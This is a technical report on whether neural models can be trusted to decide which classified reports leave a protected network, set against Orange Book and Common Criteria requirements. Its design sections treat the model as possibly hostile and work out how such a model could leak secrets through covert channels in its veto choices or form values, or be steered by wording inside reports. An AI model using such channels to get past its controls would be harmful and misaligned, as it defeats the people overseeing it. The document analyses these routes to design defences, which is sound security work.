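# High-assurance security criteria and neural models that make release decisions

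## Trusted release, evaluation and accreditation

Organisations that keep secrets also have to share information with people who may not see those secrets. For example, a military headquarters sends reports to allies, and an intelligence service warns local police. For each document, a person or software has to make a release decision about whether it may leave the protected system and in what form. High-assurance security criteria are published standards for judging software trusted with such decisions. The best known are the US Orange Book of 1983 and its international successor, the Common Criteria. The top levels of both require software that is small, open to analysis and backed by formal proof.

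Neural models, the programs behind current AI systems that read and write text, are well suited to reading reports, but they fit high-assurance security criteria badly. A release model is a neural model that makes release decisions or helps to make them. Whether to trust one depends on ideas that mostly predate neural models, the oldest being the security level.

### Security levels and the trusted downgrader

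In the United States, classified information is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and everything else is informally called Unclassified. A label can also include categories, such as a project name, that restrict access further. The Department of Defense (1985) defined a security level as the combination of a classification and a set of categories. One level dominates another if its classification is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. In symbols, (c₁, K₁) dominates (c₂, K₂) when c₁ ≥ c₂ and K₁ ⊇ K₂. Secret with the category "Project A" dominates plain Secret. Secret with "Project A" and Top Secret with "Project B" do not dominate each other, so information may not pass in either direction.

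In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the MITRE Corporation, built a mathematical model of military security on this ordering. Under its simple security condition, a program may read a file only if the program's level dominates the file's. Under its *-property (pronounced "star property"), a program may write to a file only if the file's level dominates the program's. Together, these two rules allow information to stay at its level or move up, but not down.

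The *-property exists because of the programs people run, since people with a Secret clearance presumably do not paste secrets into unclassified files themselves. Nibaldi (1979) explained in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* that control over reading might be enough on its own if untrusted software never copied information to a lower level, by accident or on purpose. A Trojan horse, a useful program with hidden code inside, runs with its user's access rights and could make such a copy without the user noticing, but the *-property blocks the copy whatever the hidden code does.

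Without exceptions, though, rules of this kind make a system very hard to use. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a memoir by Schaefer, one of the Orange Book's architects, describes an early case. ADEPT-50 was a time-sharing system of the late 1960s that the Pentagon used during the Vietnam War. It gave each new or altered file the lowest level that dominated every file the user had opened in that session, and it limited access to people who could already open all of those files. Opening one highly classified file therefore raised the label on everything the user wrote afterwards in that session. The list of permitted readers soon shrank to a single person, and users created files that they could not reopen once they had closed them. ADEPT-50 tracked which files a session had opened but did not consider what the new text contained.

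Much of the information in a Secret document is not itself secret. Nibaldi gave the example of an unclassified extract from a classified document. Copying the extract into an unclassified file breaks the *-property, and changing its label breaks the model's rule that labels stay fixed. Bell and LaPadula had provided for such cases with the "trusted subject", a program permitted to depart from the policy in a stated way. The Department of Defense also allowed data to move to a lower level, but only with authority for its "downgrading". A component that holds this authority is a trusted downgrader.

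Nibaldi pointed out that a trusted subject needs its own model of how it may depart from the general rules, and a proof that the code corresponds to that model. The wider the subject's duties, the harder both are to produce. A downgrader that passes only fixed-format position reports, with every field inside an allowed range, has narrow duties, while one that reads free text and judges whether a paragraph would reveal a source has duties about as wide as a trusted subject could have.

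### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer and hired James P. Anderson's company to plan the research. The study's panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes programs to take control of the operating system. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access by every program. Its rules form a table with a row for each subject (a user or a running program), a column for each object (a file, a device or another program), and the permitted operations in the cells. When a program tries to read a file, the mechanism looks up the matching cell and allows or refuses access.

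Anderson set three conditions for such a mechanism:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system invokes it on every access. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same conditions.
- It is small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

The condition on size causes the most trouble for neural models, and Anderson meant it strictly. "Small enough" amounted to being capable of proof, according to Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*. The study's example of failure was GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day. With its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which was far too many, and the hardware suspended its memory checks while most of the system ran. Nor did Anderson accept attack tests as a way round the problem. If a team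 of friendly attackers fails to break in, all anyone can conclude is that the security of the system is unknown. (No such team was known to have failed.)

Many useful systems could not meet the condition on size, so the Department of Defense wrote its criteria around a broader term. The trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a system's security policy to hold. It may be a small kernel, a "front-end security filter" or an entire system. The department defined such a filter forty years ago as a process that applies a security policy to data before releasing it outside the system, which is a fair description of today's release software.

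The boundary of the TCB depends on what the policy relies on, so a designer cannot draw it for convenience. Where an application enforces the policy, its code belongs inside the TCB, together with the parts of the operating system that it needs. If a neural model's output alone is enough to release a report from a Secret network, the model is therefore part of the TCB, including its weights. The only way to keep it out is to design the rest of the system so that the policy holds even when the model is wrong. Designers have a strong incentive to do this, since the department also warned that confidence in a TCB becomes harder to reach as its code grows.

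### The Orange Book and the Common Criteria

The Orange Book, named for the colour of its cover, is formally titled *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. Schaefer dated the orange version to 15 August 1983, after more than a year of drafts, and the Department of Defense reissued it as a standard in December 1985. Evaluators placed each product in one of seven classes, which rise from D through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Products in the C classes let users control access to their own files. The B classes add labels and mandatory access rules based on them, and at B3 the TCB has to satisfy all of Anderson's conditions. A1 requires the same features as B3 but stronger evidence, in the form of a formal specification and verification of the design.

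The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) summarizes the Orange Book's classes and lists its faults. Commercial users found the Orange Book's emphasis on disclosure excessive, it offered little on networks, and vendors gained nothing from security features beyond its requirements. The Council regarded it as an interim stage. The emphasis on disclosure suits a release model, where disclosure is the failure in question, so the Orange Book remains a useful yardstick here despite its age.

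The Common Criteria are an international scheme. Laboratories test products against published specifications, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* explains, and member countries recognise one another's certificates. Cyprus became the 36th member in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019, arguing that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security, but it still recognises certificates from other member countries.

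The Orange Book centred on one kind of policy, the protection of labelled information. Under the Common Criteria, a developer writes a security target, which describes what the product's security functions must do, and evaluators check the product against it. Each of these statements, written in the standard's format, is called a security functional requirement. The part of the product that the evaluators examine is called the target of evaluation. A separate scale of evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, sets how much evidence the developer must supply, with formal methods required at the top of the scale.

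This flexibility means that a laboratory could, in principle, evaluate a release model, but the evaluation could also serve no purpose. Common Criteria (2022) warns that unsuitable methods or irrelevant security properties can lead to "meaningless evaluation results", and the current edition of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), keeps the warning. For example, a vendor could obtain a certificate for the login screen and audit log of a release product. Even if the certificate were sound, it would give no reason to believe that the product catches protected material.

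### Evaluation and accreditation

Evaluation is an independent examination of a product against published criteria. Accreditation is an official's decision to accept the remaining risk and let a system operate in a given place. The Department of Defense stated in its criteria that a completed product evaluation does not amount to accreditation for any particular use, and that the approving official keeps final responsibility. The Common Criteria exclude accreditation from their scope and treat evaluation results as one input to it, because an accrediting official also has to consider buildings, staff and procedures, for which other methods of assessment work better.

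Under the Common Criteria, the official who owns the risk should check that the security problem in the developer's document matches the real one, that the place of use meets the stated assumptions, and that the operators follow the developer's guidance. If any of these checks fails, the official cannot rely on the assurance. For example, a laboratory might evaluate a release product for English-language supply reports at a site where every operator holds a clearance. That evaluation would not cover the security problem of an official who wants to use the product for intelligence reports in two languages. When users find a new flaw and the developer corrects the product, the old evaluation may also no longer be valid, and keeping the assurance requires a new one.

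### What a neural model is

A neural model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that are set by a training process rather than from instructions that people wrote. Models that handle text commonly have billions of weights. Training starts with random weights. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this over enormous quantities of text, then train the model further on its intended task. Nobody writes a rule such as "withhold any report that names an informant", and nobody can find such a rule by reading the weights as one reads code. To produce text, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word. The surrounding software picks one at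 random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the choice is random, the same report can get "release" on one run and "withhold" on the next.

The code that carries out this arithmetic can be fairly short, and an evaluator could examine it in the usual way. But that would show little about what the model will release, because that depends on the weights. The weights therefore count towards the size of the mechanism, and there are thousands of times more of them than there were instructions in GCOS III.

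### The example system

One example will carry the numbers from here on. It is invented, and its figures describe no real installation.

A release model stands between a Secret network and a less protected one. It handles 1,000 reports a day, of which 100 contain material that must not pass. It can release a report whole, withhold it, cut passages and release the rest, or rewrite it and release the new version. Cutting leaves only sentences that were in the original, but rewriting produces new ones, which can reveal a protected fact without repeating a word of the source.

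The alternative is for people to check every report. At ten minutes each, this takes 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours, every day, which would require 21 reviewers working eight-hour shifts without breaks. The organisation would like to avoid most of this work.

The most important figure for security is the false release rate, which is the share of documents containing protected material that the model releases with some of that material still in them. If the model reviews 1,000 reports a day and 100 contain protected material, a false release rate of 1% means one such report gets out every day. A rate of 0.1% means one every ten days, or about 36 a year. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this rate, because a model that released every report would be 90% accurate but have a false release rate of 100%. A low false release rate is not enough to make a model useful, since a model could achieve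 a rate of zero by withholding everything.

An official now has to decide whether the model may take over some or all of those 167 hours of daily checking. What evidence would justify letting this model decide?

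## What the highest assurance levels require, and why

Under the Orange Book, evidence that the most sensitive systems are secure should come mainly from their design, with testing in support. The Department of Defense reasoned that no test of something as complex as a computer system can be exhaustive, so a later attack might always succeed where the testers had failed. When designers add security to an existing system, the trusted computing base (TCB) ends up covering most of that system, and test results are the only good evidence about it. For this reason, the department put such systems in the lower classes. A release model is similar, since people learn what it will release mainly by running it.

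### B3 and the minimal TCB

Class B3 is the first to require a minimal TCB. Designers must build the TCB around a protection mechanism that is complete, conceptually simple and precisely defined. They must also put "significant system engineering" into reducing the TCB's complexity, and exclude every module that is not critical to protection.

The Orange Book sets no maximum number of lines of code. Anderson's third condition required a mechanism "small enough" for complete analysis and testing, and the department had loosened this slightly to "sufficiently simple organization and complexity." In principle, a large mechanism could pass if it were simple. A release model would still fail, because nobody has a simple description of how its weights determine which reports leave the network.

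B3 also requires the developer to supply a formal model of the security policy, prove that it is consistent with its axioms, and describe every function, error message and effect at the TCB's interface. The developer must then give a "convincing argument" connecting this description to the model. The developer must also search for covert channels, which are paths not meant for communication that can leak information in violation of the policy.

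A team that knows the implementation thoroughly also tests the product by studying its design documents, source code and object code and trying to defeat the policy. Even near the top of the scale, the department allowed a product to pass with a few correctable implementation flaws, as long as the team found no design flaws and there was reasonable confidence that few flaws remained.

This rule is hard to apply to a release model. If the example model released a report that names an informant, the team could not tell whether the design or the implementation was at fault. There is no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining the model on that report may change its decisions on other reports.

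### A1 and the proved design

Most of the extra evidence that A1 requires is formal. The earlier example of the downgrader for fixed-format position reports illustrates how this evidence fits together, with P(m) meaning "every field of message m is in range".

The work begins with a formal model of the policy and a proof that the model is enough to support it. Here, a state of the system is secure if P(m) holds for every message in the outgoing queue. Bell and LaPadula's Basic Security Theorem supplies the pattern of proof, which is an induction. For a starting state s₀ and every permitted operation r, the developer shows that:

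- secure(s₀) is true
- if secure(s) is true, then secure(r(s)) is true

It follows that no sequence of permitted operations, however long, can lead to an insecure state. Testing cannot establish this, because the number of possible sequences is unlimited.

The developer next writes a formal top-level specification, which defines in mathematical notation what each function of the TCB does. For the downgrader, Release(m) adds m to the queue if P(m) is true. Otherwise it leaves the queue unchanged and returns an error. The developer then shows that the specification is consistent with the model, which guards against design flaws. An empty queue is secure because it contains no messages, and neither outcome of Release can put an out-of-range message into a secure queue. The department asked for formal techniques for this step only where verification tools existed, and accepted informal arguments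 elsewhere.

The developer then matches the parts of the specification to the parts of the code. A reviewer can point to the lines that check each field and ask what any leftover lines are for. This defends against planted code, such as an extra instruction that skips the check when a message has a certain serial number. A1 also requires the product's delivery to be controlled, so that nobody can swap in an altered copy on the way to the customer.

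Finally, A1 calls for formal methods in the search for covert channels, although informal ones are acceptable for timing channels. This search has to be separate from the proof because a Trojan horse on the Secret side of the downgrader could encode a secret in its choices among positions that are all in range. The secret would leak even though every message satisfied P and the proof still held. The developer has to justify any channels that remain.

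A1 did not require proof of the source code, though people often believe it did. It required only an informal demonstration that the code matched the specification. The department put source-level proof under the heading "Beyond Class (A1)", among improvements that were mostly out of reach in 1985. It noted that operating system code had proved difficult to verify, and that such proofs succeeded only when the lowest-level specification was very close to the code. In the same passage, the department looked ahead to checking compilers and hardware, whose correctness was largely assumed under A1.

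The example release model runs into a problem well before anyone examines its code. Unlike "every field is in range," the condition "nothing in this report would reveal a source" has no exact definition. Without one, nobody can write a formal model of the policy or begin the proofs that depend on it. A smaller neural model would have the same problem.

### EAL6 and EAL7, component by component

In Common Criteria (2022), each assurance level is a package of numbered components. The component ADV_FSP.6, for example, belongs to the development class (ADV) and the functional specification family (FSP). A higher final number means a stricter requirement. The table below covers the components that matter most for a release model. "Semi-formal" means written in a standard format with fixed terms or diagrams, and "formal" means written in mathematical notation with rules of proof.

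| Component | EAL6 | EAL7 | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV_SPM.1, formal model | A formal model and a proof that it has the required security properties | Same | A contradictory or misunderstood policy |
| ADV_FSP.5 and .6, functional specification | Semi-formal description of every interface | Adds a formal description | Ways in that nobody has examined |
| ADV_TDS.5 and .6, design | Semi-formal description of every module | Adds a formal specification of the subsystems, with a proof that it matches the functional specification | Design flaws |
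| ADV_INT.3, minimally complex internals | Well-structured code that is not overly complex | Same | Flaws hidden by complexity |
| ADV_IMP.2, implementation | All the code, mapped to the design | Same | Planted or unexplained code |
| ATE_COV.3 and ATE_FUN.2, coverage and order of tests | Tests of every interface, with an analysis of whether their order matters | Same | Untested interfaces |
| ATE_DPT.3 and .4, depth of tests | Tests down to the modules | Tests down to the code | Untested paths inside the product |
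| ATE_IND.2 and .3, independent tests | The laboratory repeats a sample of the developer's tests | The laboratory repeats all of them | Mistaken or selective test results |
| AVA_VAN.5, vulnerability analysis | The laboratory looks for weaknesses and attacks the product at the highest attack potential | Same | Flaws that only an attacker would look for |

EAL7 is stricter than EAL6 in only five places. The table lists four, and the fifth is the requirement for a measurable model of the development process. Both levels also require controls on changes and on the development site.

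Even at EAL7, proof only connects the formal model to the functional specification, and the functional specification to the subsystems, which are the large blocks of the design. The descriptions of modules below the subsystems are semi-formal, and the developer demonstrates with a mapping, rather than a proof, that they correspond to the code. The evaluators do not have to read all of the code. ISO/IEC (2022) requires access to the entire implementation, but describes a complete examination as impractical in almost all cases and probably no better than examining well-chosen samples.

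ADV_FSP.6 requires the developer to list every error message in the code, including those that no documented interface can produce, and explain why each one is there. An unexplained message may come from a code path that the specification left out. A release model has no equivalent list, since any wording in a report may trigger behavior that nobody has tested.

ADV_INT.3 does not clearly rule out neural models, because its wording is flexible. ISO/IEC found products too varied for a single definition of "well-structured" or "complex", so the developer explains which characteristics to judge by, and the evaluator analyses the internals. Near-identical layers should not be enough to make a neural model well structured, though a vendor might argue that they are. Simple internals are supposed to help people understand the product and design tests for it, and a regular arrangement of layers does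 not help them understand or test the decisions made inside those layers.

ADV_IMP.2 raises a similar problem. The developer must supply the implementation in enough detail to generate the product without further design decisions. A file of weights, together with the code that runs it, arguably meets this requirement. But if the source code is obfuscated, meaning that a program has scrambled it so that people cannot follow it, the developer must also give details of the scrambling so that evaluators can obtain the readable version. A developer cannot do the equivalent for weights, because they have no readable version.

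The most serious obstacle may be the formal model. The 2022 edition changed this component, and *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a summary by the evaluation laboratory atsec, lists the new requirement for a formal model of the product's security functionality. Under the previous edition, the developer could choose which policies to model. The formal model must now cover every security functional requirement, and the proved properties must cover every security objective for the product. (The summaries of EAL6 and EAL7 still contain the older wording about "select" policies.) If the security target requires that the neural model release no protected material, the developer has to express that requirement mathematically. Leaving it out would make the formal work possible, but the certificate would then give no assurance about what the neural model releases.

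A vendor cannot claim EAL6 "except for the formal model", because Common Criteria does not recognise a level with one of its components removed. Adding components to a lower level is allowed, so EAL4 with the vulnerability analysis from EAL7 would be a valid claim. EAL4 is the highest level a developer is likely to reach economically with an existing product line, and anyone who adapts a general-purpose language model to release decisions is starting from an existing product.

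In practice, EAL7 suits only products with "tightly focused security functionality that is amenable to extensive formal analysis". Data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, are a good example, and at least two have received EAL7 certificates. They usually use an optical link with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. A data diode can keep a Secret network from sending anything at all, which is a much easier task than deciding which reports the network may send.

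### What changed in 2026

The current edition does not relax any of these requirements. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025), which ran to 263 pages by October 2025, collected errors in the 2022 edition for the next revision. In April 2026, ISO/IEC published a new edition of the volume that defines the levels, and named revised terminology and corrected mistakes as the main changes.

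The volume containing the detailed requirements followed in May. In it, ISO/IEC revised the terminology and added one developer action that had been missing from the formal model component. The ISO/IEC final draft kept the strictest components for specification, design, code and testing, and renamed the formal model family "Formal TSF model". TSF is the Common Criteria's term for roughly what the Orange Book calls the TCB. There is no family of components for trained models.

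### Products at the top of the scale

Few products reached A1. The first, in the mid-1980s, was Honeywell's SCOMP, a minicomputer with a security kernel and extra hardware that checked access to memory and devices. A handful of others followed, including a secure network server from Boeing and a network processor from Gemini Computers. SCOMP's successors, the XTS series, were evaluated only at B3 and later at EAL5, even though organisations used them to move data between networks at different security levels.

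Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX security kernel shows the commercial risk of building for A1. Work began in 1981 on a kernel that would let several operating systems share one computer, each at its own security level. The developers aimed for A1 from the start and built the kernel in layers, with roughly 50,000 statements of code. The system worked, and customers were trying it when Digital cancelled it in 1990 because it expected too few sales.

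The verification of the seL4 kernel went further than A1 or EAL7 requires. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that its C code, about 8,700 lines, behaves as specified. The proof took around 20 person-years, or about 11 without the development of tools and methods, while designing and writing the kernel had taken about two. Testing had found 16 defects, and the proof work found another 144. Those 144 are probably the best argument for formal methods in this record, because the kernel was already running and its developers were experts.

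The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later work extended it to the compiled program and to the flow of information between programs. At the original rate of about 435 lines per person-year, proving the VAX kernel correct would have taken about 115 person-years. Better tools have since reduced the work a proof takes, but they do not provide the missing definition of what a release model should withhold.

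### Certified chips and the ROCA flaw

A high rating can also coexist with a disastrous flaw. In 2017 researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic published an attack, known as ROCA, on security chips made by Infineon. The chips generated keys for RSA, an encryption method in which the owner keeps two large prime numbers secret and publishes their product. Anyone who can recover the primes from the product can use the owner's key. To save time, Infineon's software looked only for primes of the form

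p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is the product of the first several dozen primes or more, depending on the length of the key. This restriction left so few candidates for p that an attacker could search for them. For a key of 1,024 bits, the search took at most about three months on one processor core. For 2,048 bits it took roughly a century, which a thousand cores could cut to a month or two. The researchers estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected, and Estonia suspended the certificates on some 760,000 identity cards.

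The flawed software was in products certified at EAL5 with additions. For chips of this kind, the additions normally include AVA_VAN.5, the same vulnerability analysis that EAL7 requires. The software had been in use with the flaw since 2012 or earlier.

More proof that the code matched the design would probably not have exposed the flaw, because the software generated primes as its designers intended. The ISO/IEC list of causes of vulnerabilities allows for this, since it recognizes that a product can have every required function and still be insecure. Only a stated requirement for how unpredictable the primes had to be, and a serious attempt to check it, would have exposed the problem. The evaluators missed this flaw, and evaluators of release models may also miss mistakes that follow patterns nobody has thought to look for.

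### The US move to protection profiles

The United States invented graded evaluation but largely gave it up from 2009, when the National Information Assurance Partnership, which runs the US Common Criteria scheme, began moving from assurance levels to protection profiles. A protection profile is a standard set of requirements and specified tests for one type of product, such as a firewall or a mobile phone. Under the old approach, two laboratories could do rather different work when evaluating similar products at EAL4, because vendors wrote their own security targets and much depended on the evaluators' judgement. The partnership wanted results that were comparable, repeatable and available before the product was out of date.

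Since 2014, members of the Common Criteria arrangement have generally recognised one another's certificates only up to EAL2, unless the evaluation follows a profile they developed together. Some European schemes still certify chips at much higher levels and recognise the results among themselves.

The current Common Criteria standard supports the profile approach through "exact conformance", which limits an evaluation to the scope of the profile it claims. A product that claims exact conformance cannot add components to an assurance level in the profile. This keeps evaluations comparable, but vendors get no credit for extra proof. A vendor who wanted a US certificate for a release model would first need a suitable profile that specified the tests such a model should pass. That might suit a neural model better than EAL6 does, since specified tests are at least possible. But it would give up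 the Orange Book's main point, that test results alone cannot justify the highest trust.

### Cost, delay and the case for the criteria

The usual complaint about high assurance is that it took too long and cost too much. Evaluation could add years to a project, and customers often had to choose between a certified version and a current one. The need to re-evaluate a changed product also discouraged developers from improving it. The VAX kernel is the standard example, and the complaint is fair for commercial products. Steven Lipner, who managed the VAX project and had earlier helped review the Orange Book, later wrote the book's history in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015).

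In that account, Lipner also credits the Orange Book with helping to make features such as access control and auditing standard in commercial operating systems, although he says its goals for high assurance mostly went unmet. In 2012 he and two colleagues argued that designers of virtual machines could still learn from the VAX kernel, which Digital had abandoned long before.

Schaefer's memoir offers a broader defence, that the Orange Book distilled the soundest principles researchers had found. It reports that many of the book's authors expected those principles to work for databases and networks as well as for single computers. The case for this is strongest for the principles about how to build a system: state the policy exactly, keep the trusted part simple, and account for all of its code. None of these depends on the technology of 1983. ISO/IEC does not rule out other ways of gaining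 assurance and would consider adding them once they are mature.

The argument from cost is also weaker for the example system than it was for Digital. The example system's 167 hours of daily checking add up to about 61,000 hours a year, or roughly 35 person-years at 1,750 working hours per person. The whole seL4 proof took 20 person-years, which is less than seven months of this checking. An organisation of this kind could afford to prove a component the size of seL4 if someone can state exactly what the component has to do. It could prove a filter that blocks every message outside a fixed format, but not a model that has to recognise a hint about an informant in ordinary prose.

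## Deciding how much of the release decision the model makes

A release model that decides alone has to meet the high-assurance criteria itself. The table below compares a neural model with billions of weights against the main requirements at the highest assurance levels of the Orange Book and the Common Criteria. The verdicts are judgements, and a vendor could dispute some of them.

| Requirement | Verdict | Reason |
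|---|---|---|
| The system invokes the mechanism on every release | Met | Ordinary code can send every report through the model |
| Nobody can tamper with the mechanism | Met in part | Access controls protect the file of weights, but wording inside a report can steer the decision |
| Small and simple enough for complete analysis | Not met | Nobody has a simple account of how billions of weights produce a decision |
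| Formal model of the policy | Not met | "Would reveal a source" has no exact definition |
| Functional specification | Met in part | The developer can specify the format of inputs and outputs, but not which reports lead to which decision |
| Design description | Met in part | The developer can describe every layer, but no layer has a security task of its own |
| Complete implementation, mapped to the design | Met in part | The developer can hand over all the weights, but cannot explain what each one is for |
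| Search for covert channels | Met in part | Analysts can set a limit for a yes-or-no answer, but rewritten text has too many places to hide information |
| Tests of every interface, down to the code | Met in part | A laboratory can run millions of reports, but cannot cover every possible wording |
| Resistance to attack at the highest attack potential | Not met | A laboratory can carry out the attacks, but current models are unlikely to withstand them all |
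| Control of versions and delivery | Met | A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, identifies the weights exactly |

Passing some parts of an assessment does not mean that a model passes as a whole. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* that existing certification schemes fail on machine learning models because they expect components with unambiguous behaviour. They proposed separate evidence on the training data, the training process and the finished model, and tested this approach on a malware detector. The training data passed because it contained no planted samples. The training process failed because it lacked two standard techniques for resisting attacks, and the finished detector caught none of the malware the researchers had disguised. Their scheme would still allow a certificate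 for the data alone.

### Why a small program does not make the trusted part small

The verified seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C. A model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, has more than 900,000 weights for each of those lines. Verifying only the short code that runs the weights would not show that the model makes correct release decisions, though a vendor might argue that this code is the real program and the weights are only data. A proof that the code does its arithmetic correctly would hold equally for weights that someone had trained to release every report.

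A large amount of data can be acceptable if people can check it piece by piece. A reviewer can judge each name in a list of a million approved place names without looking at the others, and a mistake affects only messages that contain that name. A neural model's weights can't be judged individually in this way, and a single weight can affect the decision on almost any message.

### Moving the model out of the TCB

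The first practical step is therefore to reduce what people have to trust, before anyone collects evidence about the model. A vendor can do this in the design, or merely on paper. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study of how Common Criteria evaluations go wrong, describes security targets that leave a security function to the product's surroundings, for example by declaring that a company directory handles login. The function then becomes an assumption that nobody evaluates. Each such transfer may be reasonable, but after enough of them the evaluation establishes little. A security target that assumed "the model correctly identifies protected material" would be an extreme case.

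Patel also warns against the opposite mistake of drawing the boundary so wide that the vendor must provide evidence about parts it does not control. A company that builds a release product on another firm's language model is likely to have this problem, since it may know little about how that firm trained the model.

One way to test whether a design really takes the model out of the TCB is to suppose that an opponent chose the weights. If the release policy then fails, the model is still in the TCB, even if the security target places it outside. The example system could use any of four designs, which give very different results on this test.

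### The model advises a reviewer

In the most cautious design, the model marks suspicious passages and a person decides whether to release the report. The TCB contains the software that displays the report, records the approval and ensures that only the approved text leaves. The last task takes some care because office documents can contain comments or deleted text that never appear on the screen. The model's remarks must stay on the Secret side. As long as the reviewer reads the whole report, none of the requirements in the table applies to the model.

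The drawback is that reviewers still do most of the work. If the marks cut the reading time from ten minutes to seven, the daily total falls from 167 hours to 117, and the organisation needs 15 reviewers instead of 21.

Reviewers could save much more time by relying on the marks. Suppose the model flags 95 of the 100 protected reports and 55 harmless ones, and reviewers glance at each of the other 850 for one minute. The work drops to about 39 hours, but five protected reports a day now get only a glance. An opponent who chose the weights could make the model leave any report unmarked. Once reviewers rely on the marks, the model is part of the TCB, even though the software hasn't changed. A laboratory would probably not notice, since it examines the product before reviewers form this habit. The accrediting official could check for it later by adding test reports whose protected passages are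 deliberately left unmarked.

### The model can only withhold

In this design, a separate mechanism must approve each message, and the model can only veto it. Let R(m) mean that the mechanism approves message m, and V(m) that the model vetoes it. The system releases m only if R(m) is true and V(m) is false, so every released message satisfies R, whatever the model's weights are. The trusted computing base contains the approving mechanism and the few lines of code that combine the two decisions.

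A model with hostile weights could still do some damage. If recipients can tell that a report is missing, say from a gap in the serial numbers, the model could signal to them by choosing which reports to veto. At one bit per report, that is at most 1,000 bits a day, or about 125 characters. Renumbering the released reports would close the gaps, though delays might still reveal that a report is missing. The model could also withhold an urgent warning to an ally, so any requirement to deliver reports on time does apply to the model.

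If people are the approving mechanism, the model mostly improves security. Suppose that reviewers alone miss 2% of protected reports, which means two leaks a day. The model then screens the reports first and vetoes 95 of the 100 protected ones, along with 45 harmless ones. Reviewers read the remaining 860, which takes 143 hours. If their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, they release about one protected report every ten days. Leaks fall by 95%, but the reviewers' work falls by only 14%, and the organisation withholds 45 harmless reports a day unless somebody rechecks them.

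The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the model and the reviewer are both likely to miss a subtle hint. Reviewers may also become less careful when only 5 of 860 reports contain anything to find.

### The model fills in a form

A model can take over more of the work if its output cannot contain prose. Suppose it reads a report and fills in a hazard warning by choosing one of 64 sea areas, one of 16 hazards, one of 4 levels of urgency and one of 32 dates. Ordinary code checks each field against its list, builds a new message from the values and discards anything else the model produced. The TCB contains this code and the lists. The earlier proof for fixed-format position reports applies with little change, since the condition on every field is exact.

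This form can express 64 × 16 × 4 × 32 = 131,072 different warnings, which is 17 bits of information. The organisation has to accept in advance that any of them may be released, whatever the source report said. The model can't release an informant's name by mistake, because the form has no field for one. But it can still send a false warning, so it needs to be tested for accuracy. A model with hostile weights could also use the choice of values as a code. At 300 warnings a day, that code could carry 5,100 bits, or about 640 characters, and the developer would have to justify this covert channel or make the form smaller.

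If 300 of the 1,000 reports suit such a form, the model saves 50 hours a day. The model can also choose which reports to treat this way, since a bad choice still produces only an approved kind of warning. The warnings leave out anything that does not fit the fields, such as an analyst's reasons for believing a source, and people still have to read the other 700 reports.

### The model releases free text

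This design saves all 167 hours. The model reads each report, cuts or rewrites it if necessary, and releases the result with nobody else involved. The only usefulness lost is the harmless material the model withholds by mistake. But if the weights are hostile, the policy fails immediately. The TCB therefore contains the weights, the model's written instructions, the code that runs the model, and the processors and drivers underneath. Every requirement in the table applies.

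If the model may cut text but not rewrite it, ordinary code can check that every released sentence appeared in the original. This prevents the model from hiding information in new wording, but not from releasing an original sentence that names an informant.

An organisation can also combine designs. In the example, it could use forms for 300 reports and have reviewers read those of the rest that the model did not veto. That would leave roughly 100 hours of reading a day without putting the model in the TCB.

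### What people can now prove about the surrounding code

Outside the free-text design, security depends largely on ordinary code, and proofs about such code have become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal verification start-up, in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

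The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of varied inputs to find crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers turned each test into a statement that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof checker verified them. The work took a few weeks.

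OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions is about 600,000 lines long. It also reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat, a library that reads XML, a common document format. Such flaws matter for a release product because it needs libraries like this to open reports before any model receives them.

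Nobody has to trust the model that wrote these proofs. Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction* that a proof checker is small and rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks. In the form design, an untrusted model likewise produces something that simple trusted code can check.

The checker has to be sound, though. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker, proved sound, for small programs that users load into the Linux kernel. Its developers tested it alongside the checker from another project, BCF, on about 64 million altered certificates. *Keel* never crashed or hung, while the same tests found five numbered bugs in BCF's checker. The developers tested *Keel* despite the proof because the proof relied on assumptions about how the compiled code would behave on a real machine.

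Proving that a release filter never crashes is weak assurance, because a filter that released everything could also run without crashing. A form checker needs a proof that it releases only messages whose every field is on the approved list. OpenNET reports a proof of this stronger kind, in which Claude showed that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code matches its published standard. A form checker is far simpler than zlib, so an organisation could probably obtain such a proof in weeks.

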